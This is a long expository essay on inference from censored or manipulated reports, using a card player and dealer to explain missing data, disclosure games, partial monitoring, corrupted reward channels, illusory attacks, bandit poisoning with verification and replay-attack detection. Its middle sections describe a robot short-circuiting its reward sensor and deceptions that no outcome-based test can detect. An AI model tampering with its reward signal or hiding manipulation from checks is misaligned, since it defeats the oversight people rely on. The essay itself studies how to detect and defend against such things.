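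Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. One of his two conditions for anyone who weighs evidence by likelihood ratios is that the data must be missing at random, meaning that, given the values the analyst saw, the observed pattern of gaps would have been equally probable whatever the missing values were. The dealer who hides losses violates this condition because he would never have hidden a win.

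Rubin's other condition is that the parameter governing the gaps must be distinct from whatever the analyst wants to learn. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, explain how the two conditions work together. When both hold, the probability of the whole record splits into two factors:

P(record) = P(this pattern of gaps) × P(the results she saw).

Only the factor for the results depends on the game's odds, so the other factor cancels when she compares hypotheses about those odds.

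The dealer who blanks 30% of hands regardless of the result meets the first condition but violates the second, because his rate of blanks depends on whether he is honest. Suppose he has also cut her chance of winning to 0.40, and that the 16 announced hands in her record were nine losses and seven wins. Those results alone favor cheating by a factor of 1.2⁹ × 0.8⁷, or about 1.1. Including the four blanks raises the factor to about 10.6. If she ignored the blanks, she would lose nearly all of her evidence, even though a blank was equally likely after a win or a loss.

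Whether she can ignore the reporting also depends on the kind of guarantee she wants. Suppose a dealer tends to hide losses but happens to announce every result one evening. Nothing is missing from that record, so it satisfies Rubin's definition, and she can compute a likelihood ratio for the odds from the results as usual. For a false alarm rate, the condition must hold for every possible pattern of gaps, because the rate covers every evening that might have occurred, including those on which he would have hidden some losses. Seaman and colleagues describe how two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, disagreed in print about such a complete record because one applied the condition to the realised pattern and the other to all possible patterns.

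The player cannot learn from her record whether results are missing at random. If she truly won 57% of hands and a faulty screen blanked 30% of them at random, she would also see 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 blanks per hundred. The two explanations differ only in the results she didn't see, so she can't tell which is right until she can inspect the account.

If she has no idea how the dealer chooses what to hide, she can still consider every possible result for the blanks. With 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 blanks, her true share of wins lies between 40% and 70%. *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) develops this cautious approach into a "conservative updating rule", which makes no assumption about the process that hides the data. The drawback is a wide range, which here includes both a bad game and a very good one.

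### The host's rule in the Monty Hall problem

Sometimes the reporting rule alone determines the answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers to let her switch to door 2. Most people first think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car, so switching makes no difference.

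Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, solves the Monty Hall problem by comparing how likely the host's action was for each possible location of the car. In the standard version, the host always opens a door that has a goat and that the contestant did not choose, picking at random if there are two. Suppose the contestant chose door 1 and the host opened door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host had a 1/2 chance of opening door 3. If it is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. The open door therefore favors door 2 by two to one, and switching wins with probability 2/3. If the host follows other rules, the same open door can imply different odds.

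| How the host behaves | Chance he shows a goat at door 3 if the car is behind door 1 | Same, if the car is behind door 2 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens an unchosen door with a goat, at random if there are two | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens either unchosen door at random and might reveal the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always opens the lowest-numbered unchosen door with a goat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
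| Opens a door with a goat and offers a switch only if her first choice was right | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, point out that the best-known statement of the puzzle leaves all of these open. It doesn't specify that the host had to open a door or offer a switch. They also complain that many published solutions reach 2/3 by arguments that would give the wrong answer for a slightly different host. One common argument is that the contestant's door keeps its original 1/3 chance because she knew the host would show her a goat. This argument fails for the host who opens the lowest-numbered door, because her door's chance drops to zero when he opens door 3 and rises to 1/2 when he opens door 2.

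Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain that a person may cross out the possibilities a message excludes and rescale the rest only if the message was equally likely in every situation it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and it extends Rubin's idea from missing data to vague data. In the standard Monty Hall problem, where the contestant has picked door 1, the host can't satisfy the condition for both of the other doors. He must open door 3 whenever the car is behind door 2, so crossing out door 3 is correct only if he also opens it every time the car is behind door 1. But then he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who sees door 2 opened and treats the other two doors as equally likely is wrong. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather infrequently.

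A contestant who doesn't know the host's habits may still know enough to act. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, stresses that the original question asked for an action, not a probability. *Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle and a related 3-prisoner paradox* (2020) notes that he also treated the problem as a two-person game and found that switching is the minimax solution, the one with the best worst case. A contestant who picks her first door at random and always switches wins whenever her first choice was wrong, which happens two times in three wherever the car is. This result requires the host to always open a door with a goat and always offer the switch. A host who can choose when to offer it can make her lose every time she accepts.

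### When a skeptic can force disclosure

The host's motives matter because he decides what to reveal. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom (in *Good News and Bad News*) independently showed that a skeptical audience can sometimes use such motives to infer what an informed person is withholding.

Suppose casinos pay back between 80 and 100 cents per dollar staked, with every figure in that range equally common. Each casino knows its own figure and can publish a certified statement of it for free. It can stay silent, but it cannot publish a false figure. Players prefer casinos that pay back more, so each casino wants them to think its figure is high.

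If players assumed that a casino that published nothing paid the average of 90 cents, every casino above 90 would publish. The rest would then average 85, and once players realized this, every casino above 85 would publish too. The average among those left would fall to 82.5, then 81.25, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling. In the end only a casino that pays exactly 80 has nothing to gain by publishing, so players are right to read silence as the worst possible figure.

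The argument fails if publishing costs something. If certification costs the equivalent of one cent per dollar staked, casinos that pay back less than 82 cents per dollar stay silent. Players then assume a silent casino pays back 81 cents. A casino that pays back 82 cents is no better off publishing, because the certification cost cancels the one-cent gain in what players believe it pays.

It also breaks down if some casinos really have no figure to publish, a case Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985. Suppose a fraction λ of casinos don't know their own figure, and players can't tell which ones. If figures are spread evenly over the range, casinos with figures in the lowest √λ/(1 + √λ) of it can stay silent and hide among the uninformed. When λ is 5%, this is the lowest 18% of the range, or everything below about 83.7 cents. About 22% of all casinos are then silent, and more than three quarters of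 those are hiding a bad figure.

Punishing silence does not necessarily lead to more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they catch him withholding an estimate of the value of what he sold them. Dye finds that the seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of detection rise, possibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller stays silent, which makes silence more attractive.

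In practice, silence isn't always a sign of poor quality either, and a learner who assumes it is can badly misjudge the best performers. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites a study by Luca and Smith in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites a study by Bederson and colleagues in which restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while others used good ratings to stand out from weaker competitors.

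Unravelling gives the card player a simple test. If the dealer can easily turn over his cards after each hand but refuses, she has reason to suspect the worst. She has much less reason if the house rules sometimes forbid showing them, or if many honest dealers don't bother.

### Feedback that always arrives but reveals little

A learner may also get a signal in every round that reveals little or nothing about her reward. Partial monitoring is the general model for this. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, describe it as a repeated game between a learner and an opponent. The learner knows two matrices, each with a row for every action and a column for every outcome. In each round, the opponent picks a column and the learner picks a row. The corresponding entry in the loss matrix is her loss, and the one in the signal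 matrix is the signal she sees. She sees her loss only if the signal reveals it.

For example, suppose the player must guess whether a face-down card is red or black, and a wrong guess costs her 1. She never learns whether a guess was right. She can instead give up the hand, at a cost of 1, and look at the card. The two matrices, side by side, are:

| Action | Loss if red | Loss if black | Signal if red | Signal if black |
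|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess red | 0 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Guess black | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| Look | 1 | 1 | "red" | "black" |

In 2014 Gábor Bartók and four co-authors classified such games by minimax regret, which is the regret of the best method against the worst opponent. They found that, ignoring logarithmic factors, this regret grows at one of only four rates. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes, including degenerate games the earlier work had left open. Small changes to the guessing game produce all four growth rates.

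| Version of the game | Minimax regret over T hands | Growth rate at a million hands |
|---|---|---|
| She may pass at no cost, and sees nothing | 0 | 0 |
| She must guess, and sees whether she was right | order √T | 1,000 |
| She must guess blind or pay 1 to look | order T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| She must guess, and sees nothing | order T | 1,000,000 |

When passing carries no penalty, no guess can do better than passing, so the learner needs no information. She learns which color is more common through ordinary play when she sees whether each guess was right.

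When she has to pay to look, learning reduces what she earns. After n looks, she can recognize an imbalance between red and black only if it is larger than about 1/√n. If it is smaller, she may keep guessing the wrong color and lose up to the order of T/√n over the whole game. The looks cost about n. The sum of these two amounts is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and it is then also of order T^(2/3). She should choose which hands to look at randomly, so that the opponent can't arrange those hands to mislead her.

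If she must guess and gets no feedback, no method helps, because she cannot tell an all-red deck from an all-black one. However she divides her guesses, she will be wrong at least half the time on average with one of the two decks, while a player who always guessed that deck's color would never be wrong.

In general, the class depends on how the learner can compare the actions that might be best. If playing those actions produces the signals she needs to compare them, her regret is of order √T. If she must also play an action she would otherwise avoid, it is of order T^(2/3). If no combination of signals allows the comparison, regret is linear. Bartók and colleagues mention an everyday example of the T^(2/3) case, in which a shop sets a price for each customer and sees only whether the customer buys. A sale doesn't reveal how much more the customer would have paid. Earlier work had proved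 this pricing problem hard, but they show that under some reasonable extra assumptions their algorithm reduces the regret to order √T.

Regret is linear in the blind game partly because it compares the player with someone who knows the color of the deck, which no player could know. In 1999, Aldo Rustichini proposed measuring regret instead against the best result a learner could guarantee given how often each signal appears. By that standard, a player who tosses a coin for every blind guess has no regret, because no one could guarantee being right more than half the time. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (2022) analyzes how this kind of regret grows.

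### False beliefs that no one tests

A learner can also stay wrong when the signals are clear, if she never takes the action that would correct her. Suppose the dealer is honest, and bold play wins 48% of hands while cautious play wins 44%. The player believes that the dealer cheats whenever she plays boldly, so that bold play would win only 34%. She therefore always plays cautiously and wins 44% of the time, as she expected. Nothing she sees contradicts her belief, and she wins on average 40 fewer hands per thousand than she would by playing boldly.

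Levine and Fudenberg (1993) formalized this in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to her beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, but may be wrong about situations that never arise. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, each strategy must be the best response to what the others would really do. Levine and Fudenberg claimed that under certain conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved this with a counterexample.

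Some false beliefs correct themselves. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique*, contrast these equilibria with the case of a policy maker who wrongly expects a new policy to work, then learns from its results that the belief was wrong. The card player would likewise correct too high an opinion of bold play, because she would play boldly and see the results, but too low an opinion keeps her from trying it. The upper-confidence-bound rule guards against this because its margin for uncertainty leads her to return to arms she has hardly tried. Without such a rule, a few bad hands early in the evening may be enough to create a lasting false belief, and people do sometimes stop exploring too soon.

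Fudenberg and Levine conclude that players can escape only if they experiment enough with the actions they have been avoiding. The player needs about 130 bold hands to tell a 34% chance of winning from a 48% chance with a 5% risk of each kind of error. If her suspicion is right, she will win about 13 fewer hands during the test than if she had kept avoiding bold play. If it is wrong and she has a thousand hands to play, switching to bold play will win her about 40 more. Ignoring the small risk that the test misleads her, it is worth running if she thinks there is at least a 25% chance that she is wrong. With ten thousand hands to play, a 3% chance is enough. But a player who is completely certain that the dealer cheats has no reason to test him, however long she plans to stay.

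Beliefs about what would happen several steps away are harder to disprove. The code of Hammurabi settled some accusations by sending the accused into a river, on the theory that the guilty were more likely to drown. If it had relied on a belief that lightning strikes every offender, a single offender who wasn't struck would have disproved it. To learn that guilt doesn't affect who drowns, people would have to see offenders commit the offense, be accused, and survive the river about as often as the innocent did.

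## Deceptions that no test on outcomes can expose, and what a trusted check adds

A player with a false belief about bold play can correct it by playing boldly, but no experiment can expose certain false beliefs. Suppose again that her winnings go into an account she can't check until she leaves, and a screen shows the result of each hand. At an honest table, bold play wins 60% of hands, cautious play wins 40%, and the screen is accurate. At a crooked table, bold play wins 40%, cautious play wins 60%, and the dealer reverses every result shown on the screen. At both tables, she sees bold play win 60% of hands and cautious play win 40%. If she believes the screen at the crooked table, she will play boldly all evening and win 20 fewer hands per hundred than she would by playing cautiously.

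### Why no test can tell the two tables apart

Let h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ) be her history, the list of everything she did and saw over n hands. Its probability is a product with two factors for each hand:

P(h) = ∏ π(a_t | history before hand t) × E(o_t | history before hand t, a_t).

The factor π is her strategy, which is the same at both tables because she can react only to what she has seen. The factor E is the chance of each report given her action, which the dealer has also made the same. Every history therefore has the same probability at both tables, whatever strategy she uses.

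A test is any rule for accusing the dealer with some probability φ(h) after history h. Its false alarm rate is the sum of φ(h)P(h) over all histories at the honest table, and its chance of catching the crook is the same sum at the crooked table. Each history has the same probability P(h) at both tables, so the two sums are equal. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore catches only 5% of these crooked dealers, and she would do as well by ignoring her record and accusing 5% of dealers at random.

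*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) states the limit in terms of the KL divergence. When the divergence is zero, no decision rule beats random guessing. The paper puts both error rates at 1/2, but they only have to add up to 1. For example, a player who never accuses anyone of cheating has a false-alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 1.

The limit weakens gradually as the two tables become more different. By Pinsker's inequality, a test's chance of catching the crook exceeds its false alarm rate by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between the two tables' distributions over the whole history. If the divergence for one evening's play is 0.02, a test with a 5% false alarm rate catches the crook at most 15% of the time. But divergences add up over independent evenings, so a test over many evenings can catch a dealer who is nearly undetectable on any one of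 them.

### Flipping the reward and the corruption together

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of pairing into a general theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, a learner moves between states, and each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The learner sees only C_s(R(s)), where C_s is a corruption function that may turn any reward into any other and may differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Regret is how much less true reward the learner collects than one that knows the true rewards from the start.

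For every such world they construct a mirror world, in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The two changes cancel:

C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)).

The learner therefore sees the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. If it earns G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the most and the least that any strategy could earn in the original world. The most that any could earn in the mirror world is then t − m. The learner's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

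M − m is also the regret of the worst possible strategy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where this regret is largest proves the theorem. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no strategy has a worst-case regret below half of the largest possible worst-case regret.

Suppose a player can sit at table A, where the screen always shows a win, or at table B, where it always shows a loss. If the screen is accurate, she misses a win each time she plays a hand at B. If it reverses every result, she misses a win each time she plays at A. Her regret is the number of wins she misses, so over a hundred hands her regrets in the two cases add up to 100. If she trusts the screen and always plays at A, her regret is either 0 or 100. If she splits her hands equally between the tables, it is 50 in both cases, which is the best guarantee available.

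As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the result is unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between what the learner sees and what it earns. It is also a worst-case result, so someone who thinks a fully reversed screen is very unlikely should still sit at table A. But she needs grounds for that belief other than what the screen shows.

Limiting the number of corrupt states may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues also show that a Bayesian learner trying to maximize its true reward can end up with nearly the largest possible regret even when only a few states are corrupt, most states pay reasonably well, and the learner can go anywhere and stay there. Suppose ten tables have screens showing average payoffs of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two screens are wrong. The player visits them all and, unless she has some special reason for doubt,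 settles at the table showing 1.0. Her observations would be the same if that table really paid 0.1 and the table showing 0.1 really paid 1.0. In that case she earns 0.9 less per hand than she could, and nothing she observes gives her a reason to leave.

She can reduce this risk by being less selective, which Everitt and colleagues study as quantilisation. Before each hand, she could pick a table at random from the five showing 0.6 or more. If every table pays between 0.1 and 1.0, two wrong screens can then cost her at most 0.5 per hand, which happens when the tables showing 0.8 and 0.9 both really pay 0.1. If every screen is accurate, the same caution costs her 0.2 per hand.

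### The price of staying hidden

The dealer who reversed every report went undetected because the two tables were exact mirror images. Usually a deceiver has to limit its changes to stay hidden. Franzmeyer and colleagues study an adversary who alters what a victim observes about the state of the world before the victim acts. They call an attack perfectly illusory if it changes something but leaves the probabilities of the victim's observations unchanged, and ε-illusory if it changes the distribution of the whole history by a KL divergence of at most ε.

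Their example has one step. The world is in the first state with probability 1/3 and the second state with probability 2/3. The victim sees the state, picks one of two actions, and gets a reward that depends on both. In card terms, the dealer uses a red deck for a third of the hands and a blue deck for the rest, a light shows the player which deck is in use, and the right way to play depends on the deck.

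A dealer who doesn't mind getting caught shows the wrong color every time, so the player always plays wrongly. But the light then shows red on two thirds of the hands instead of one third. Each red light doubles the likelihood ratio against the dealer, and each blue one halves it. Wald's test with 5% error rates takes about 14 hands on average to expose him.

To stay hidden, he must show blue for a red deck exactly as often as he shows red for a blue one. Only a third of the hands use a red deck, so he can lie about at most all of those and half of the blue ones. The light then shows red on a third of the hands, as it should, and she plays correctly only on the third where the deck and the light are both blue.

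| | Light shows red | Hands on which he misleads her | Her average return in the paper | Her return if every right play pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest dealer | 1/3 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Full deception | 2/3 | all | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden deception | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The paper's figure of 1/6 implies that the two states pay differently. If wrong plays pay nothing, the three returns require a right play to pay 2 with the red deck and 1/2 with the blue one. With equal payoffs, her return under the hidden deception would be 1/3. Either way, the hidden deception does less harm per hand than the full one, but a patient dealer may still prefer it. With the paper's payoffs, the full deception earns him about 14 units by the time she catches him, while the hidden one earns that much in 17 hands and keeps earning.

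The player can also protect herself without detecting anything. If she ignores the light and always plays as though the deck were red, she earns 2/3 on average whatever the dealer does. Believing the light earns her 1 if he is honest and 1/6 if he is running the hidden deception. She should believe it only if she thinks the chance of deception is below 40%.

### When hiding costs the deceiver little

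A deceiver can falsify more reports without being exposed when the possible outcomes are closer to equally likely. If a player should win a fraction p of her hands, a dealer who falsifies reports without changing this fraction must reverse as many wins as losses. He can therefore reverse at most twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. In a game she should win 90% of the time, he can reverse up to a fifth of the hands. In an even game, he can reverse all of them. Similarly, if red and blue decks are used equally often, he could show the wrong color every time.

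Franzmeyer and colleagues use such a symmetry in simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The starting positions are symmetrical, so the attacker shows the victim the mirror image of the real start, then simulates and displays how that imaginary pole would respond to each of the victim's actions. The victim sees a pole that obeys the usual laws of motion, even though the real pole is moving differently.

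The limit is also weak if the learner doesn't know the honest probabilities. A player who doesn't know how often the red deck should appear can't object to seeing it on two thirds of the hands, so the dealer may be free to lie every time.

The most important factor is whether she sees what she really earns. In the one-step example, the deception stays hidden only if she doesn't learn her reward. Otherwise, the dealer's lies about the deck would show up as an unusual number of wrong plays. If every history contains her true payoffs, a perfectly hidden deceiver can't change her average earnings. That average is the sum over histories of each history's earnings times its probability, and he has left all those probabilities unchanged, so her strategy earns exactly as much on average as it would with an honest dealer.

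A dealer who cheats on real payoffs must therefore leave some trace, but he can keep it small. Suppose the game is even, each bet is one stake, and he wants the best test on n hands to do no better than 5% false alarms and 5% misses. He can then lower the player's chance of winning by about 1.645/√n, which earns him about 3.3√n stakes in total. He gains 330 stakes over 10,000 hands but only 3,300 over a million, or a third of a percent of what she bets. This limit on his gain does not apply when she sees only a screen instead of real payoffs.

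### Sequences that only look random

The tests so far could use unlimited computing power. A player with realistic computing limits may also miss differences that are detectable in principle.

Suppose the dealer decides the results of 1,000 hands with a program that expands a secret 256-bit number, called the seed, into 1,000 wins and losses. Honest coin tosses could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different records, while the program can produce at most 2²⁵⁶. A player with unlimited computing power could list all the program's possible records and accuse the dealer if the record she saw was among them. She would catch every dealer who used the program and accuse an honest one with probability at most 2⁻⁷⁴⁴. But a machine that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to finish the list.

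Cryptographers call such a program a pseudorandom generator if no feasible test does noticeably better than this player could without her list. More exactly, for every test whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the seed, the difference between the probability that it flags the generator's output and the probability that it flags true coin tosses must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in that length.

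This definition covers all feasible tests, including ones nobody has thought of, but Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that we only need to consider attempts to predict the next result. Suppose a test flags the generator's records 10 percentage points more often than records of true coin tosses. Starting with a record of 1,000 coin tosses, we can replace them with the generator's hands one at a time, from first to last. The 10-point difference is spread over 1,000 replacements, so at least one must contribute 0.01 points or more. Someone who finds that replacement can use the test to predict that hand from the earlier ones with at least 50.01% accuracy. If no feasible method can predict any hand that well, no feasible test can have a 10-point advantage.

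Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Johan Håstad and three co-authors showed in 1999 that these generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but proving it would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

A pseudorandom game isn't necessarily bad for the player. If she bets by any feasible method, she will win about as much as she would against true coin tosses, because otherwise her winnings would be a feasible test for telling the two apart. The danger is that a dealer who has the seed knows every result in advance. If he raises the stakes before hands she will lose, she can catch him by comparing her results at high and low stakes. But if he uses the seed where she can't see, for example by tipping off a friend who bets on her hands, her own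 record will still look random to any feasible test.

### Forecasts that an ignorant dealer can defend

All the tests of a dealer's honesty so far assumed that the player knew the odds. Suppose instead that before each hand the dealer announces the player's chance of winning, such as 47% and then 52%. She wants to know whether he understands the game or is making up the numbers. He can choose each number in light of everything that has happened so far, which gives him much more room to deceive her than someone who states the odds once.

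She might test him by betting against his numbers, as in Shafer's method. Let p be the chance he announces that she will win the hand. She may buy or sell tickets at price p, each of which pays 1 if she wins. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer showed in 2005 how he can beat this test if he knows her betting rule and the number of tickets she buys varies continuously with p. He announces a price at which she would neither buy nor sell, if there is one. Otherwise, she would buy at every price or sell at every price. If she would buy, he announces 100%, so she pays 1 for tickets that can never pay more than 1. If she would sell, he announces 0%, so she gives the tickets away. Her capital therefore never grows, even if he knows nothing about the cards.

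Alvaro Sandroni had proved a more general result in 2003 for tests that end after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose a test has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing can choose his forecasts at random in a way that also gives him at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes are.

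The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Nature picks the sequence of results, possibly at random, and the forecaster wants to pass. If he knew how nature would randomize, he could announce the true probabilities and pass 95% of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, he can also choose a randomized plan in advance that passes at least as often, whatever nature does. He needs to know the test to choose this plan, but not the results.

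Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests that can go on forever, provided that they are "future-independent", meaning that the verdict at any time depends only on the results and forecasts up to then. The result needs this condition, because in 2009 they constructed a test without it that rarely rejects the truth and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. The forecaster must give a complete theory at the start, with probabilities for every hand after every possible history, and the verdict can depend on predictions for hands that nobody has played yet.

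The player can also escape by narrowing the range of possible truths. In 2010, Nabil Al-Najjar, Sandroni and two co-authors gave a general condition under which this works. Suppose she knows that her chance of winning is the same on every hand, so she makes the dealer name one number for it in advance. After 1,000 hands, she passes him if her share of wins is within 3.1 percentage points of his number. A dealer who knows the true chance passes at least about 95% of the time. If he doesn't know it, however he picks his number, there is some true chance for which he passes only about 6% of the time. The minimax argument fails here because nature could choose the chance itself at random. A random mixture of constant chances isn't a constant chance, so the rules don't let the dealer announce it.

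Limits on computation can also help her. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra described a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can't always pass unless he can solve problems that computer scientists believe are infeasible.

Before play begins, a player should make the dealer commit either to fixed odds or to a full rule for calculating them. This doesn't help her tell apart two tables that produce the same reports, since a dealer could comply equally well at either one. To distinguish them, she needs information that the dealer doesn't control.

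### More than one place to look from

One source of such information is a second view of the same reward. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the learner gets information about a state's reward only while in that state, so nothing contradicts the inflated reward it sees in a corrupt state. They propose decoupled feedback, in which a learner in one state can also receive reports about the rewards of other states. For instance, a person might carefully evaluate a situation the learner isn't currently in.

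Suppose there are two tables, each with its own screen. Each screen reports on both tables, and at most one screen is lying. If both screens report that table A pays 0 and table B pays 1, the player can believe them, because both would be lying if the payouts were different. If each screen reported only on its own table, the same numbers would leave three possibilities: both reports are true, A really pays 1, or B really pays 0.

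Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt, which means that reports received there may be false. The learner can work out every true reward if it can observe each state either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the reports are wrong, so the majority must be right. For example, if up to two screens may show false reports, five views of each table are enough.

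They prove that a learner under these conditions will learn all the true rewards in a finite time on average, and that its average regret per step then shrinks towards zero. The time given by their proof is very pessimistic. For ten tables that a player can move between freely, their formula gives 400,000 hands. If she chooses her seat at random and each hand yields a report on one random table, she needs only about 520 hands on average to get a report on every table from each of the ten, including itself.

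All this relies on the deceiver not controlling too many of the viewpoints. If he can make all the screens show the same false picture, the mirror argument applies again. Everitt and colleagues consider the assumption natural for faulty sensors, since whether a sensor fails may depend on where the learner is. They think it fits less well when the reports come from a person with biased judgment, who could be wrong about a state from every viewpoint.

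### Verified outcomes

The player might instead pay to see the true result of some hands through a channel that the dealer can't alter. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, ask how many verified outcomes a bandit learner needs. Their attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the resulting reward, and can then change the reported reward to anything between 0 and 1. Regret is calculated from the true rewards. Without verification, falsifying on the order of log T reports is enough to ruin any learner with logarithmic regret.

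The simplest method verifies every reward until the learner can identify the best arm with at most a 1/T chance of error. The learner then plays that arm for the rest of the game and ignores all further reports, so the attacker can no longer influence its choices. The expected number of checks is at most of order log T/Δ² for each poorer arm, where Δ is the gap between its mean reward and the best arm's, and the regret is of order log T/Δ. These bounds hold even if the attacker falsifies every unverified report.

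Suppose the player knows that one of two ways of playing wins 20 percentage points more often than the other, but not which one. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 460 verified hands of each are enough for a game of 10,000 hands. A game of a million hands is a hundred times as long but needs only about 50% more checks, or 690 of each.

Rangi and colleagues prove that if the number of verified rewards grows more slowly than log T, some attacker can make the regret grow faster than log T, whatever method the learner uses. The attacker can make all the unverified reports useless by giving them the same distribution for every arm. The learner then has only the verified rewards to tell the arms apart, and it needs a number of them that grows with log T to reduce its risk of error to about 1/T.

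They also show that with K arms, N checks and an attacker who can falsify everything else, regret can be as high as order T√(K/N), and they conclude that a learner can't recover fully unless it checks a constant fraction of all rounds. This is consistent with the earlier result because here the gap can shrink as N grows, so that it is always too small for N checks to detect reliably. If each check adds as much regret as a lost hand, the best compromise again gives total regret of order T^(2/3), as it did for the player who had to pay to look at a card.

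Verification is even more useful for exposing fraud than for earning. Suppose the player should win half her hands, but the dealer falsely reports a loss on one hand in a hundred. Her reported chance of winning is then 0.49, and a test on the reports alone needs about 27,000 hands to detect the fraud. If she can check reports against true results, a single mismatch proves that a report was false, and checking 299 randomly chosen hands gives her a 95% chance of finding one. The number of checks needed grows with the inverse of the fraction of false reports, rather than with its inverse square as in the test on reports, because an honest dealer never produces a mismatch.

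These guarantees assume that the attacker can change the reports but not the rewards. A dealer who knows which hands the player will verify could deal those honestly and rig the others. Her checks would then be accurate, but she would learn nothing from them about the rest of the game. She should choose which hands to check only after he has dealt them, or at least keep her choice secret.

### Secret random probes

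A player who can't verify any outcome may still be able to test whether the reports respond to her actions. Suppose the screen is in another room and the dealer replays the results of an old evening on which she won half her hands. The record looks normal. But if she sometimes loses a hand on purpose, at random moments, an accurate screen shows a loss every time, while the replay shows a win half the time. If she does this five times, the chance that the replay shows a loss every time is 1 in 32. She gives up about two and a half wins to run the test.

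Engineers use this idea to protect control systems. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analyzed an attacker who records a plant's sensor readings during normal operation, then plays them back to the controller while damaging the plant. For many systems, the replayed readings are statistically the same as real ones, so the usual alarms don't go off. They proposed adding a small random signal to the control commands, which affects real readings but not replayed ones. The signal also makes the plant run slightly less well all the time.

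The simplest version has one quantity x, such as a temperature, which changes according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·[u(t) + e(t)] + w(t+1).

Here u is the ordinary command, e is the secret signal, w is natural noise, and a and b are known constants. The controller receives a reading z(t) that may or may not equal x(t). It calculates what remains after subtracting everything it can explain:

v(t+1) = z(t+1) − a·z(t) − b·u(t) − b·e(t).

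If the readings are real, v is the natural noise w. If they are a replay, they contain old noise and an old secret signal but not the present one, so v is larger on average and is correlated with e. Suppose the secret signal adds a tenth as much variance as the natural noise. Each replayed reading then adds about 0.052 to the log-likelihood ratio on average, so Wald's test with 5% errors needs roughly 50 readings. If the signal had a tenth of that variance, the test would need about ten times as many.

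Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar showed in 2017 that the method also works against attackers who do more than replay old data. The controller checks that v has the variance of the natural noise, and that it has the correct, larger variance when b·e is not subtracted. A dishonest sensor that measures the true x and can report any value will pass both checks in the long run only if the average power of the distortion it adds to the noise shrinks to zero. An attacker who watches x sees the secret signal only mixed with natural noise, so he can't separate the two to invent a false history that contains the right signal.

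The deceiver must not be able to read or predict the secret signal, or control the device that adds it. The controller must also know how the plant would respond without tampering. An insider who can read the signal as the controller generates it could add its expected effect to his false readings and pass both checks. A player who loses hands on purpose faces the same danger if the dealer running the screen can see how she plays.

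## Learning in a fully adversarial environment without detecting it

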